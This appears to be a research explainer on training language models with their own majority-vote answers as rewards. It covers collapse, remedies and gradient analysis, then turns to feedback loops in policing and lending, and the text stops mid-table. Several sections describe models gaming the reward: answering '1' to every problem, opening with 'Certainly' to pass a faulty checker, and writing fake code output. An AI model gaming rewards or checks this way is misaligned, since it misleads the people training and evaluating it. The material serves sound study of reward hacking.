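Zuo and colleagues took the majority answer from 64 rollouts and trained on 32 of them. The score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. It improved almost as much on MATH-500 as the same model trained on the gold labels for those questions. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

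A smaller model trained on AMC, another competition set, reached an average accuracy more than 20 points above that of its original majority answers. Training could not have done this by only strengthening the leading answer on each problem, so practice on some problems must have changed which answer was most common on others. The gains shrank with difficulty, from 45 points on the easiest of the five MATH-500 levels to 17 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues concluded that such training could support "unbounded lifelong learning on large-scale datasets", but their test sets had at most a few hundred problems.

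### SRT on three training sets

Shafayat and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on larger sets, with 16 problems per step and 32 rollouts per problem. They used all the rollouts for both voting and training, and measured average accuracy on held-out problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

| Training set | Problems | SRT compared with gold-label training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | About equal, but collapsed when training went beyond two passes |
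| AIME, 1983 to 2023 | 919 | About equal over ten passes |
| DAPO, mostly competition problems | 17,398 | Peaked after 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the gold-label result, then collapsed |

At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on all three sets. On DAPO, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps (6,400 to 9,600 problems, at 16 per step), before the model had seen the whole set once. Accuracy then began to fall, while training on gold labels kept improving it. The AIME result is limited evidence of stability because ten passes over 919 problems take only about 570 steps, which is about when the DAPO run peaked. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was also stable on MATH and collapsed on DAPO, with mixed results on AIME.

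As accuracy on DAPO collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence both jumped. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few incoherent words and a final answer of 1.

### Why a constant answer earns full reward

Averaged over the rollouts for one problem, the reward is the share of votes that the winning answer gets. The training objective is therefore

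J(θ) = E[(votes for the most common answer) / n]

with the average taken over problems and over the model's random attempts. In the example above, the reward was 7/16. The correct answer does not appear in the formula. J can't exceed 1, and a model that answers "1" to everything reaches that maximum, because all n votes agree on every problem. A model that finds the correct answer 60% of the time, and scatters its mistakes, scores only about 0.6. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the constant answer would have an accuracy close to zero there.

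A model that solved every problem would also score 1, as would one that gave the same wrong answer every time it saw a given problem, even if that answer differed between problems. All these models get the same reward, so training may end at whichever is easiest to reach. Shafayat and colleagues expect training to end at the constant answer when it is easier to learn than the task. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but its weight was only 0.001. Once all the rollouts for a problem agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward can't move the model away from that answer.

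### Why large training sets collapse and small ones may not

When Shafayat and colleagues ran SRT on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. They guess that the votes on so few problems soon become unanimous, so training stops before the model finds a shortcut that works for all of them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) supports the link between stability and the number of training problems. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally requires gold labels.) According to Ding, it found that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, whereas sets of 512 or more consistently led to models gaming the reward.

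Ding explains this with a model of N problems that each have two possible answers, "plus" and "minus". Half the problems lean each way at first. The score for "plus" on problem i is

z_i = u_i + λ·v

where u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ sets the strength of the shared part. In a language model, v could be a habit such as a preference for short answers or for a certain number. If η is the learning rate, training changes each score at the average rate

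dz_i/dt = (η/N)·F(z_i) + η·λ²·(average of F over all problems)

The first term strengthens the leading answer on problem i. It has the factor 1/N because each problem supplies only that share of the updates. The second term combines the pushes from all the problems. When the problems lean equally towards "plus" and "minus", these pushes cancel and their average is zero. But random sampling soon produces a slight shift towards one answer, say "plus". As long as most problems are undecided, with probabilities between 21% and 79%, this shift strengthens the pushes towards "plus" and weakens those towards "minus", so the average turns positive and the shift grows.

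The outcome depends on whether the problems settle on their separate answers before the shared shift takes over. More problems make each one settle more slowly, while the shift grows at the same rate. Collapse therefore sets in above a critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²·ln[F*/F(a)])

Here δ is the size of the first random shift, F(a) is the push at the model's starting confidence, and F* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. If the model starts by giving its favoured answers 60% of the time, F(a) is 0.048 and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.70. At 70%, F(a) is 0.084 and the logarithm is 0.14, so the training set can be about five times as large before training collapses. This fits what Shafayat and colleagues found, that training collapsed sooner on the harder DAPO problems than on MATH.

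Ding's simulations matched the formula well, but a real network did so less closely. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But predictions based on the untrained network underestimated collapse and were right no more often than predicting collapse for every run. Ding also tried a bonus for a balanced mix of answers across problems. It stopped the drift to one answer, but a different shared pattern then took over and accuracy still suffered.

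### How collapse unfolds

A model can keep reasoning correctly for a while after it stops giving correct answers. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model trained on majority votes that had to write a continued fraction as m/n and add m and n. The model correctly reached 109/33 and wrote 109 + 33 = 142, but its next sentence gave the value as 0.

Correct answers also disappear from the sample, and majority voting can then no longer select them. One cause is that GRPO, the update rule in TTRL, divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that this penalises minority answers more heavily as agreement grows. When seven of 16 rollouts give the most common answer, each of the seven has an advantage of +1.13 and each of the others has −0.88. When 15 of 16 agree, each of the 15 has +0.26 and the remaining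 rollout has −3.87, even if it is the only correct one.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through TTRL on three models. Overall, 44.5% of the problems were solvable at the start and stayed solvable, 21.6% got worse, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the votes were still changing and 3.3% after the votes settled. These two figures apparently cover only the problems that ended badly, because the model's overall accuracy on the set rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

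Despite that rise, Lin and colleagues class 53.8% of the problems in this run as degraded. They describe degraded problems as going from correct to incorrect, but at least some must have lost only part of their accuracy, because overall accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2% if all of them had become incorrect. For the stronger Qwen3-4B model, 0.8% of problems were degraded and 0.4% were newly learned.

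Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate as a warning sign that needs no gold labels. It is the share of problems whose majority answer changed since the previous step, and it typically rose early in training and then dropped before accuracy did. A falling flip rate alone is ambiguous, because votes also stop changing when the model settles on correct answers. Rising agreement is ambiguous too, because it also occurs in healthy training. The jump in KL divergence that Shafayat and colleagues saw is a clearer sign, but it came at the same time as the fall in accuracy.

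How soon a model collapses depends on what it already knows. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 1,024 problems with majority-vote rewards and tested them on other problems. Only the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made lasting gains. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for Llama models too, but they tested on the same small sets they trained on.

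### What each remedy adds from outside

The table lists the main remedies by the information they add. The last column shows whether a model could still earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question. If it could, the remedy may make collapse slower or less likely, but the incentive to collapse remains.

| Remedy | Information from outside the model | Does a constant answer still earn full reward? |
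|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Gold labels for a small test set | Yes |
| Votes weighted by tool checks | Results of running code | Yes |
| Reward that depends on a proof | Verdict of a proof check | No, unless it is correct |
| Agreement across rephrased questions | Pairs of questions known to share an answer | Yes |
| Labels stored before training | None | No |
| Labels from a slowly updated copy | None | Only once the copy gives it too |
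| Easier problems | None, or gold labels to find them | Yes |
| Larger samples | None | Yes |

Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with gold labels, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small set was enough to preserve the gains from training. But early stopping does not increase those gains, and on DAPO the peak was still a quarter short of the gold-label result.

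Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. They chose these problems either by the model's true success rate, which requires gold labels, or by the share of votes for the majority answer, which doesn't. Neither version collapsed in three passes, or about 1,090 steps, and accuracy reached the level of gold-label training on the full set. The reward soon settled near 0.9, which left little signal for the model to learn from or exploit. They say that collapse could still happen with more training.

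A third option was to have the starting model vote once on every problem, then save the majority answers and train on them. Because the saved labels differ between problems, a constant answer no longer earns full reward. Training became much more stable, and the model was about as accurate as with SRT. However, wrong saved labels are never corrected, whereas in TTRL the labels can improve along with the model.

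**A slowly updated copy.** Zhang and colleagues tried a compromise in which a second copy of the model does the voting. Each step sets the copy's parameters to a weighted average of their old values and those of the model in training, with at least 99% of the weight on the old values. Training on about 14,000 DAPO problems stayed stable with this method but collapsed with ordinary voting. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy on grade-school maths was 91.9%, against 64.1% for ordinary voting. On MATH-500 it was 77.8%, against 73.4% for ordinary voting and 83.6% for gold labels. The runs lasted roughly 300 steps. By the end, the weight on the old values was 99.99%, and at that rate the copy would need about 6,900 steps to move halfway towards a new model. The experiment therefore shows a long delay, but can't show whether the copy would eventually collapse too.

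In another version, a larger model rephrases each problem, and the majority answer to one wording becomes the label for the other. This makes a mistake triggered by a particular wording less likely to be rewarded, but a model that gives the same answer to every question is still rewarded. The method was stable on 7,500 MATH problems but collapsed on DAPO. Much of its benefit on MATH may come from the additional questions. With Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy on grade-school maths from 89.8% to 93.7%, but ordinary voting on both sets of wordings reached 93.5%.

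**Tool checks.** *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to turn each rollout into a short Python program and run it. In the paper's best setting, a rollout whose final answer matches the program's output gets five votes instead of one. In the example with seven wrong votes and five correct ones, suppose two correct rollouts and one wrong one pass the check. The correct answer then wins by 13 votes to 11.

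The checked version beat plain TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and test set, with average gains of 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 15.8% to 20.8%, or one and a half more problems out of 30. With 16 checked rollouts it reached 20.0%, which was higher than TTRL with 64 unchecked rollouts, and it generated only 40% as much text. On logic puzzles, where an exact solver did the checking, TTRL lowered a model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while the checked version raised it to 78.5%.

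The checks on maths problems were right only about 73% of the time, and counting only the rollouts that passed worked less well than giving them extra votes. With a very weak checking model, the labels were less stable than under plain voting. Weighted voting also can't select an answer that no rollout contains. Liao and colleagues tested on sets of at most 500 problems, so their results do not show whether the checks would prevent collapse on a dataset the size of DAPO.

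*JURY-RL* selects a candidate answer by majority vote and rewards it only if it passes a proof check. If the check fails, the method assigns rewards that sum to zero across the rollouts, so the model gains nothing on average from agreeing on an unproven answer.

Rahman and colleagues took a Llama model that had failed under majority-vote training and trained it on 52 billion more words and symbols of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning and correct final answers. After that, majority-vote training did improve it on other problems. The same preparation without the written-out reasoning failed. The successful preparation adds a lot of trusted information, all of it before the voting starts.

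Two methods change only how the model learns from the vote. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) blocks updates to the words that state the final answer, so that only the reasoning before them gets credit. It proves that this removes the drift to a shared answer in its model of training. Lin and colleagues reduce the reward on problems whose majority answer keeps flipping, give a small reward to strong minority answers, and often skip problems where a contested vote has become one-sided. Compared with TTRL, their method raised average accuracy on four test sets by 5.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 3.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.1 for Qwen3-4B. In one comparison using the Llama model, it cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0%.

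**Larger samples.** *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for a wrong vote. The correct answer may be the model's most probable one but lose in an unlucky sample, or a wrong answer may be the most probable. More rollouts help in the first case but make a wrong vote more likely in the second. For example, if the model gives a wrong answer 44% of the time and the correct one 31% of the time, the correct answer wins the vote about 23% of the time with 16 rollouts and about 11% with 64.

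Without outside information, a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one, so Wang and colleagues address only majorities that are wrong by chance. Their method makes more cautious updates on problems where the vote is close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test set.

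## Why many wrong labels can still train a model in the right direction

Training a model on its own majority answers can make those answers more accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) starts from an example. Before TTRL, the majority answer among 64 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of the MATH-500 problems. After TTRL, it was right on 85.2%, and even a single attempt was right more often on average than the original vote. This is puzzling because a vote on one problem only picks out the answer the model already gives most often, and adds no information about whether that answer is right.

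### One problem at a time

The usual account follows a single problem through training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* states it as a theorem, which assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable. If the model fully adapted to each vote before the next one, every round would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2, an answer that starts at a probability of 44% would rise to 61%, then to 76%, and eventually approach 100%, whether or not it is correct.

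An experiment in the same paper fits this account. It trained a small Qwen model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy instead of votes. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident.

But training on some problems also affected the model's answers to others, which a theorem about a single problem cannot explain. For six problems, the response with the highest reward was usually wrong, but training on any one of them still led the model to the right answer on two problems it had not trained on. In another test, the model's scores on two competition sets went up after it trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong.

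Wilson and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes, using 256 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. They tested it on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, nearly all of them absent from the training set. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 (20%), whereas drawing new samples from an unchanged model would correct about 7%. Only three of the 68 majority answers that were right at the start became wrong.

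The TTRL result is weaker evidence, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen the test questions before. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a test in which the model was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. In another study cited in the review, even random rewards raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points.

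### Many problems, one update

A gradient is the direction in which to change a model's parameters to raise some quantity fastest, in this case the probability of the rewarded responses. Training computes a gradient for each problem in a batch, adds them up and changes the parameters once. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so the gradient from one problem also changes the model's output on the others.

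On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues found that a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the model's output on that problem less than twice as much as a step along another problem's gradient. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output on all three models they tested. In a batch of eight, it accounted for 3% to 30%, so a wrong label harms the model's output on its own problem more when batches are small.

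The first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems on which the majority answer was wrong but some rollouts were right. The update from majority votes still raised the chance of a correct answer on 82% of these problems, by a first-order estimate, because the effect of the other problems in the batch outweighed that of the wrong label.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let G_gold be the update that gold labels would give for a batch, and G_vote the update that majority votes give for the same responses. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

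G_vote = (1 − β)·G_gold + E

The shrinkage β is the fraction of the correct update that voting fails to deliver. E is the part of the voting update at right angles to the correct one. Its length divided by the length of G_gold is the misdirection, R. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection moves the model somewhere that gold labels would not. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed:

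cos = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

After 20 steps of training on votes, β was 0.02 and R was 0.24. This gives a cosine of 0.97, or an angle of 14 degrees.

Whether R is large depends on how the errors from different problems add up. Take B vectors of length 1, and let ρ be the average cosine between pairs of them. The squared length of their sum is B, from each vector multiplied by itself, plus B(B − 1)ρ from the pairs. So

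length of the sum = √(B·(1 + (B − 1)·ρ))

If the vectors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the length is √B, like a walker's typical distance from the start after B steps in random directions. If they share even a slight common direction, the pairwise terms dominate once B is well above 1/ρ, and the length grows in proportion to B.

For Qwen3-4B-Base, gold-label gradients had an average cosine of about 0.022 on problems with a right majority. Suppose a quarter of the labels in a batch are wrong, and each wrong label adds an error as long as a correct gradient and at right angles to the correct update. The misdirection is then:

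| Problems in the batch | Wrong labels | Length of the correct update | Misdirection, unrelated errors | Misdirection, errors with ρ = 0.022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 256 | 64 | 41 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 611 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Unrelated errors shrink towards nothing relative to the correct update. Errors that share a direction level off at 0.25, and no batch size removes them. In general, if a fraction ε of the labels is wrong,

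R² = ε·(s_e/s_g)²·[1 + (εB − 1)·ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)·ρ_g]

where s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of an error and a correct gradient, and ρ_e and ρ_g are their average cosines. Wilson and colleagues call ρ_e the coherence of the errors. If it is zero, R falls to zero in large batches for any ε. In their measurements, the errors from majority votes had an average cosine of 0.0002 to 0.0004 at the start of training, no higher than gradients from a purely random reward.

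### Flipping rewards at random and by a rule

Random flips are the simplest case of unrelated errors. Suppose each reward r, which is 0 or 1, flips with probability ε. Its expected value becomes

(1 − ε)·r + ε·(1 − r) = (1 − 2ε)·r + ε

Subtracting the average reward for the problem removes the constant ε, so every advantage is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of rewards flipped, a correct response earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.3. The gap between them falls from 1 to 0.4, so the expected update points in the same direction as the correct one but is 0.4 times as large. At 50% the expected update is zero, and above 50% it reverses. For unequal error rates, Gupta and Joshi show that the factor is 1 minus the share of wrong responses accepted minus the share of right ones rejected.

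Wilson and colleagues compared random flips with flips that follow a rule. On the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they flipped the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, which teaches the model to prefer short responses on every problem. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine between the resulting update and the gold-label update was 0.77 when they flipped 10% of rewards and 0.29 at 20%. At about 30% it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. With random flips, the cosine stayed at about 1 at all these rates.

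### Measurements on five models

To compare rewards fairly, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response and then weighted the same gradients by each reward in turn. A cosine of 1 would be an unfair standard for a single batch, because even two gold-label updates differ when they come from different problems. They therefore split the problems into random halves and measured three cosines: X between the voting update on one half and the gold-label update on the other, Y between the two gold-label updates, and Z between the two voting updates. The corrected cosine is

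c = X / √(Y·Z)

It estimates how well the two kinds of update would agree without sampling noise. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, X was 0.399, Y was 0.438 and Z was 0.362, which gives about 1.00 (the paper reports 1.01). Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Model | Gold with gold (Y) | Vote with gold (X) | Corrected cosine, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.01) |
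| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97 to 1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94 to 1.07) |

This agreement does not require accurate votes. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was right on only 34% of problems. Most rewards can still be right if wrong answers are scattered. Gupta and Joshi cite a TTRL run that started with 37% of its majority labels and 92% of its rewards right.

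The table excludes problems where every rollout was right or every rollout was wrong, because gold labels give no signal on them. For Qwen3-4B-Base, these were 92 of the 256 problems. Voting still gives a training signal on many of them, and when every rollout is wrong, that signal can only favour a wrong answer. Including these problems left the corrected cosine at 0.99 but raised the misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

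Format may also explain some of the common direction. At the first step, a third of the responses contained no readable final answer. Both kinds of reward are zero for such responses, so both train the model to state an answer clearly, however inaccurate the votes are.

Other self-made rewards came close to the gold-label direction on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but measurably missed it:

| Reward | Responses with a wrong reward | Corrected cosine |
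|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer with the most confidence behind it | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen response | 18.9% | 0.96 |
| Separate reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |
| Model's own confidence, adjusted for length | not applicable | 0.97 |
| Response length alone | not applicable | −0.42 |

Rewards of this kind favour one type of response on every problem, such as confident responses or common answers. The result also depends on the model. The length-adjusted confidence reward scored 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models.

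How close an update is to the correct one depends on the size of the errors, as the formula for R implies, and on how far they point directly against the correct update, as well as on their coherence. The reward model's errors were more coherent than those of the rule that flipped 20% of rewards by length, with an average cosine of 0.054 compared with 0.043, yet the reward model's update was far closer to the correct one.

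### Why gold labels still win

Two training runs can start in the same direction and still produce different models. Wilson and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with votes and another with gold labels on the same problems, then tested both on MATH-500 after 20 steps. The accuracy of single attempts rose by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with gold labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with gold labels. So on problems outside the training set, voting produced only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy that gold labels did, and majority accuracy is the measure that rose so sharply in the TTRL result.

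Larger batches did not close the gap. The errors also cancel slightly less well between steps than within a batch. Their average cosine similarity between steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold-label gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. Over the nine measured steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk.

The labels also have to be up to date. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the responses with the starting model's majority answers, which were right almost as often as the current model's (33% of problems against 35%). The resulting update achieved 63% of what correct labels would have, compared with 98% for the current model's majority answers. This is a drawback of Shafayat and colleagues' remedy of saving labels before training.

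### Evidence for the problem-by-problem view

Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the risk of a model trained on majority votes, for problems with two possible answers. The bound includes the share of problems on which the model's most probable answer is wrong, and neither more rollouts nor more data reduces that term. One study cited by Gupta and Joshi found the majority wrong on 73% of AIME 2024 problems, and with a share that high the bound rules out very little. Because it is only an upper bound and counts every wrong label in full, it doesn't conflict with a result in which the errors cancel.

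*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) raises a concern about GRPO dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. If three of 16 rollouts give the most common answer, each of them gets an advantage of +2.08. If 12 do, each gets +0.58. The most common answer is more often wrong when it has fewer votes, so GRPO gives individual responses the most weight where the label is least reliable. The paper proposes rewarding an answer only when the votes are clearly concentrated on it. Wilson and colleagues repeated their comparison with the division by standard deviation included, and the corrected cosine moved by at most 0.01. The division may therefore enlarge some errors, but it does not seem to give them a common direction.

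Experiments that train models on deliberately wrong labels show that the error rate still matters for the final model, even if less than one might expect. Rahman and colleagues replaced some gold labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most models coped with 30% wrong labels, and Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70%, but Llama models got worse at 50% and above. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a similar method and rechecked the labels to confirm they were wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the drop in score across five maths benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

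Random errors can do serious damage too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that flipped all the rewards on a random 40% of problems. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of problems had flipped rewards, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that rate. This is probably because an update can be right on average and still be too noisy to train on. In the split-half test, agreement between gold-label updates for the Llama model of this size was only 0.44.

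### Does the account fit the known collapses?

Errors that start out unrelated can come to share a direction, and in the extreme case a model gives the same answer to every problem. In a run that *Don't Peek at the Answer* analyses, a small Qwen model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, nearly all its answers were 1, which was correct for only about 2.4% of problems. The paper's simplified model has the same feedback as Ding's, in which a score shared by all problems turns one answer's chance lead into a lead on every problem.

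Measurements early in training would miss this. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps of 256 problems, or about 6,700 problems. In Shafayat and colleagues' run on DAPO, accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems and then collapsed. The small cosine of 0.03 between errors at different steps might be the start of such a drift, but nobody has tracked it for long enough to tell.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show that a model can also learn to produce errors that were rare at first. They trained models on sums with three decimal places and deliberately added faults to the program that checked the answers. Random faults mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word, still reasoned mostly correctly, and stopped improving early. When the word was "python",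 they wrote imitation code with invented output, and accuracy fell close to zero. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. One faulty checker made accuracy collapse, while another that accepted all the same wrong answers plus others only made it plateau.

Results on repeated problems are harder for this account to explain. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when training repeats the same problems until errors accumulate, or when many problems trigger the same misconception. Yet in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, the small training sets on which training stayed stable were also the most repetitive. All runs lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so each problem was used 600 times in a set of 32, but only about 38 times in a set of 512, where the model collapsed.

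Both can be right if they describe different kinds of damage. In the run on 32 problems with mostly wrong majorities, the model settled on wrong answers to all of them within about 100 steps, as Wilson and colleagues would predict. Once the votes were unanimous, they gave no further training signal, so the harm stayed with those problems while scores elsewhere improved. This difference between trained and untrained problems may also explain why Lin and colleagues found far more problems getting worse under TTRL than becoming solvable, whereas Wilson and colleagues saw more repairs than losses. TTRL trains repeatedly on the questions it is tested on, while Wilson and colleagues tested on problems outside the training set.

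## Police patrols and loan decisions: labels that exist only where the system acts

A language model that trains on its own votes gets a label for every problem, though many of the labels are wrong. A bank gets reliable labels, because borrowers either repay or don't, but it gets none for the applicants it rejects. Police records have a similar gap, since they contain mainly the crimes that officers see or residents report. This is one-sided feedback, in which a system learns an outcome only if it acts. When a model decides where to act and then learns from the results, its mistakes can prevent it from getting the labels that would correct them.

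### Apple tasting and selective labels

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) formalised the problem. A learner sees inputs one at a time, accepts or rejects each, and finds out the correct answer only for those it accepts, much as someone who judges apples by eye has to bite one to check.

Missing answers can greatly increase the number of mistakes a learner makes. Suppose some rule in a known class is always right, and let L be the most mistakes the best learner would make if it saw every answer. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that with one-sided feedback a learner can keep its mistakes over T inputs to the order of √(L·T·log T), and that for some classes no deterministic learner can do better. If L is 10 and there are a million inputs, that is around 12,000 mistakes instead of 10, ignoring a constant factor. Almost every earlier method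 for this setting relied on random choices.

When people make the decisions, they may also act on information that never reaches the record. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases the 50 who make a good impression, and 10% of them fail to return. Of the other 50, 30% would have failed to return if released. The true rate for this record is 20%, but the rate in the data is 10%. A model trained on the data would underestimate the risk for defendants with that record, and a test on released defendants would not reveal the error. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors makes both the predictions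 and the evaluation unreliable.

Importance weights can't adjust for something nobody recorded. They also require every input to have some chance of selection. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), this is rarely a reasonable assumption here, because people whom every expert would reject never appear in the labelled data.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

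The best-known policing study is a simulation by Lum and Isaac (2016), *To predict and serve?*, which compared police records with estimated drug use in Oakland, California. Nobody had measured the real pattern of drug crime there, so they built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used a national health survey to assign drug use to its members. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as the areas outside them.

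Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of crime prediction software, on the police records for every day of 2011. PredPol borrows its mathematics from the study of earthquakes and their aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in area r at time t is

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − t_i))

where μ_r is a background rate and the sum runs over the crimes previously recorded there, at times t_i. Each record raises the prediction by θω, and the effect then fades at a speed set by ω. The areas with the highest predictions get extra patrols the next day. In the simulation, the algorithm targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

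In the first part, the simulated patrols had no effect on the data, which came from real records. For the second part, Lum and Isaac assumed that a targeted area would yield 20% more recorded crime, and added those extra crimes to the data for later days. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted areas and elsewhere then kept growing.

The 20% is an assumption, and survey answers are an imperfect guide to where drug crime happens. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the research group where Lum worked, replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, so where people live is a reasonable guide to where the crimes happen. It adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey, because extra discoveries would skew even a record that started out representative. That seems right, though how fast this happens depends entirely on how much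 extra crime a patrol finds. The loop runs on counts of crimes by place, so PredPol's defence that its algorithm uses no data on race, reported by The Markup (2021), doesn't rule it out.

### Patrols as draws from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the loop with one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds a ball of that colour.

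Suppose the urn starts with one ball for each district, and the districts have equal crime rates. The officer draws A and finds a crime there, so the urn now holds two A balls and one B ball, and the chance of patrolling A tomorrow rises from 50% to 67%. Another discovery in A raises it to 75%. A's share of the balls eventually settles, but at a level that depends on early luck, so the officer never learns that the crime rates are equal. If the urn starts with one ball each, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with ten each, the final share lies between about 29% and 71% in 95% of runs.

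If the rates differ at all, the long-run result is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the share of patrols sent to B tends to 100%. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 52.4% of them to B.

That limit can take a very long time to reach. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and follows its average path, B needs about three trillion days to reach a 90% share, because old balls never leave and each new one changes the shares less. Real systems, however, discard old data, which makes the loop much faster. PredPol, for example, trains on a sliding window of recent records. The table divides 1,000 patrols in each round according to the previous round's discoveries alone, using average numbers of discoveries.

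| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Discoveries in A | Discoveries in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
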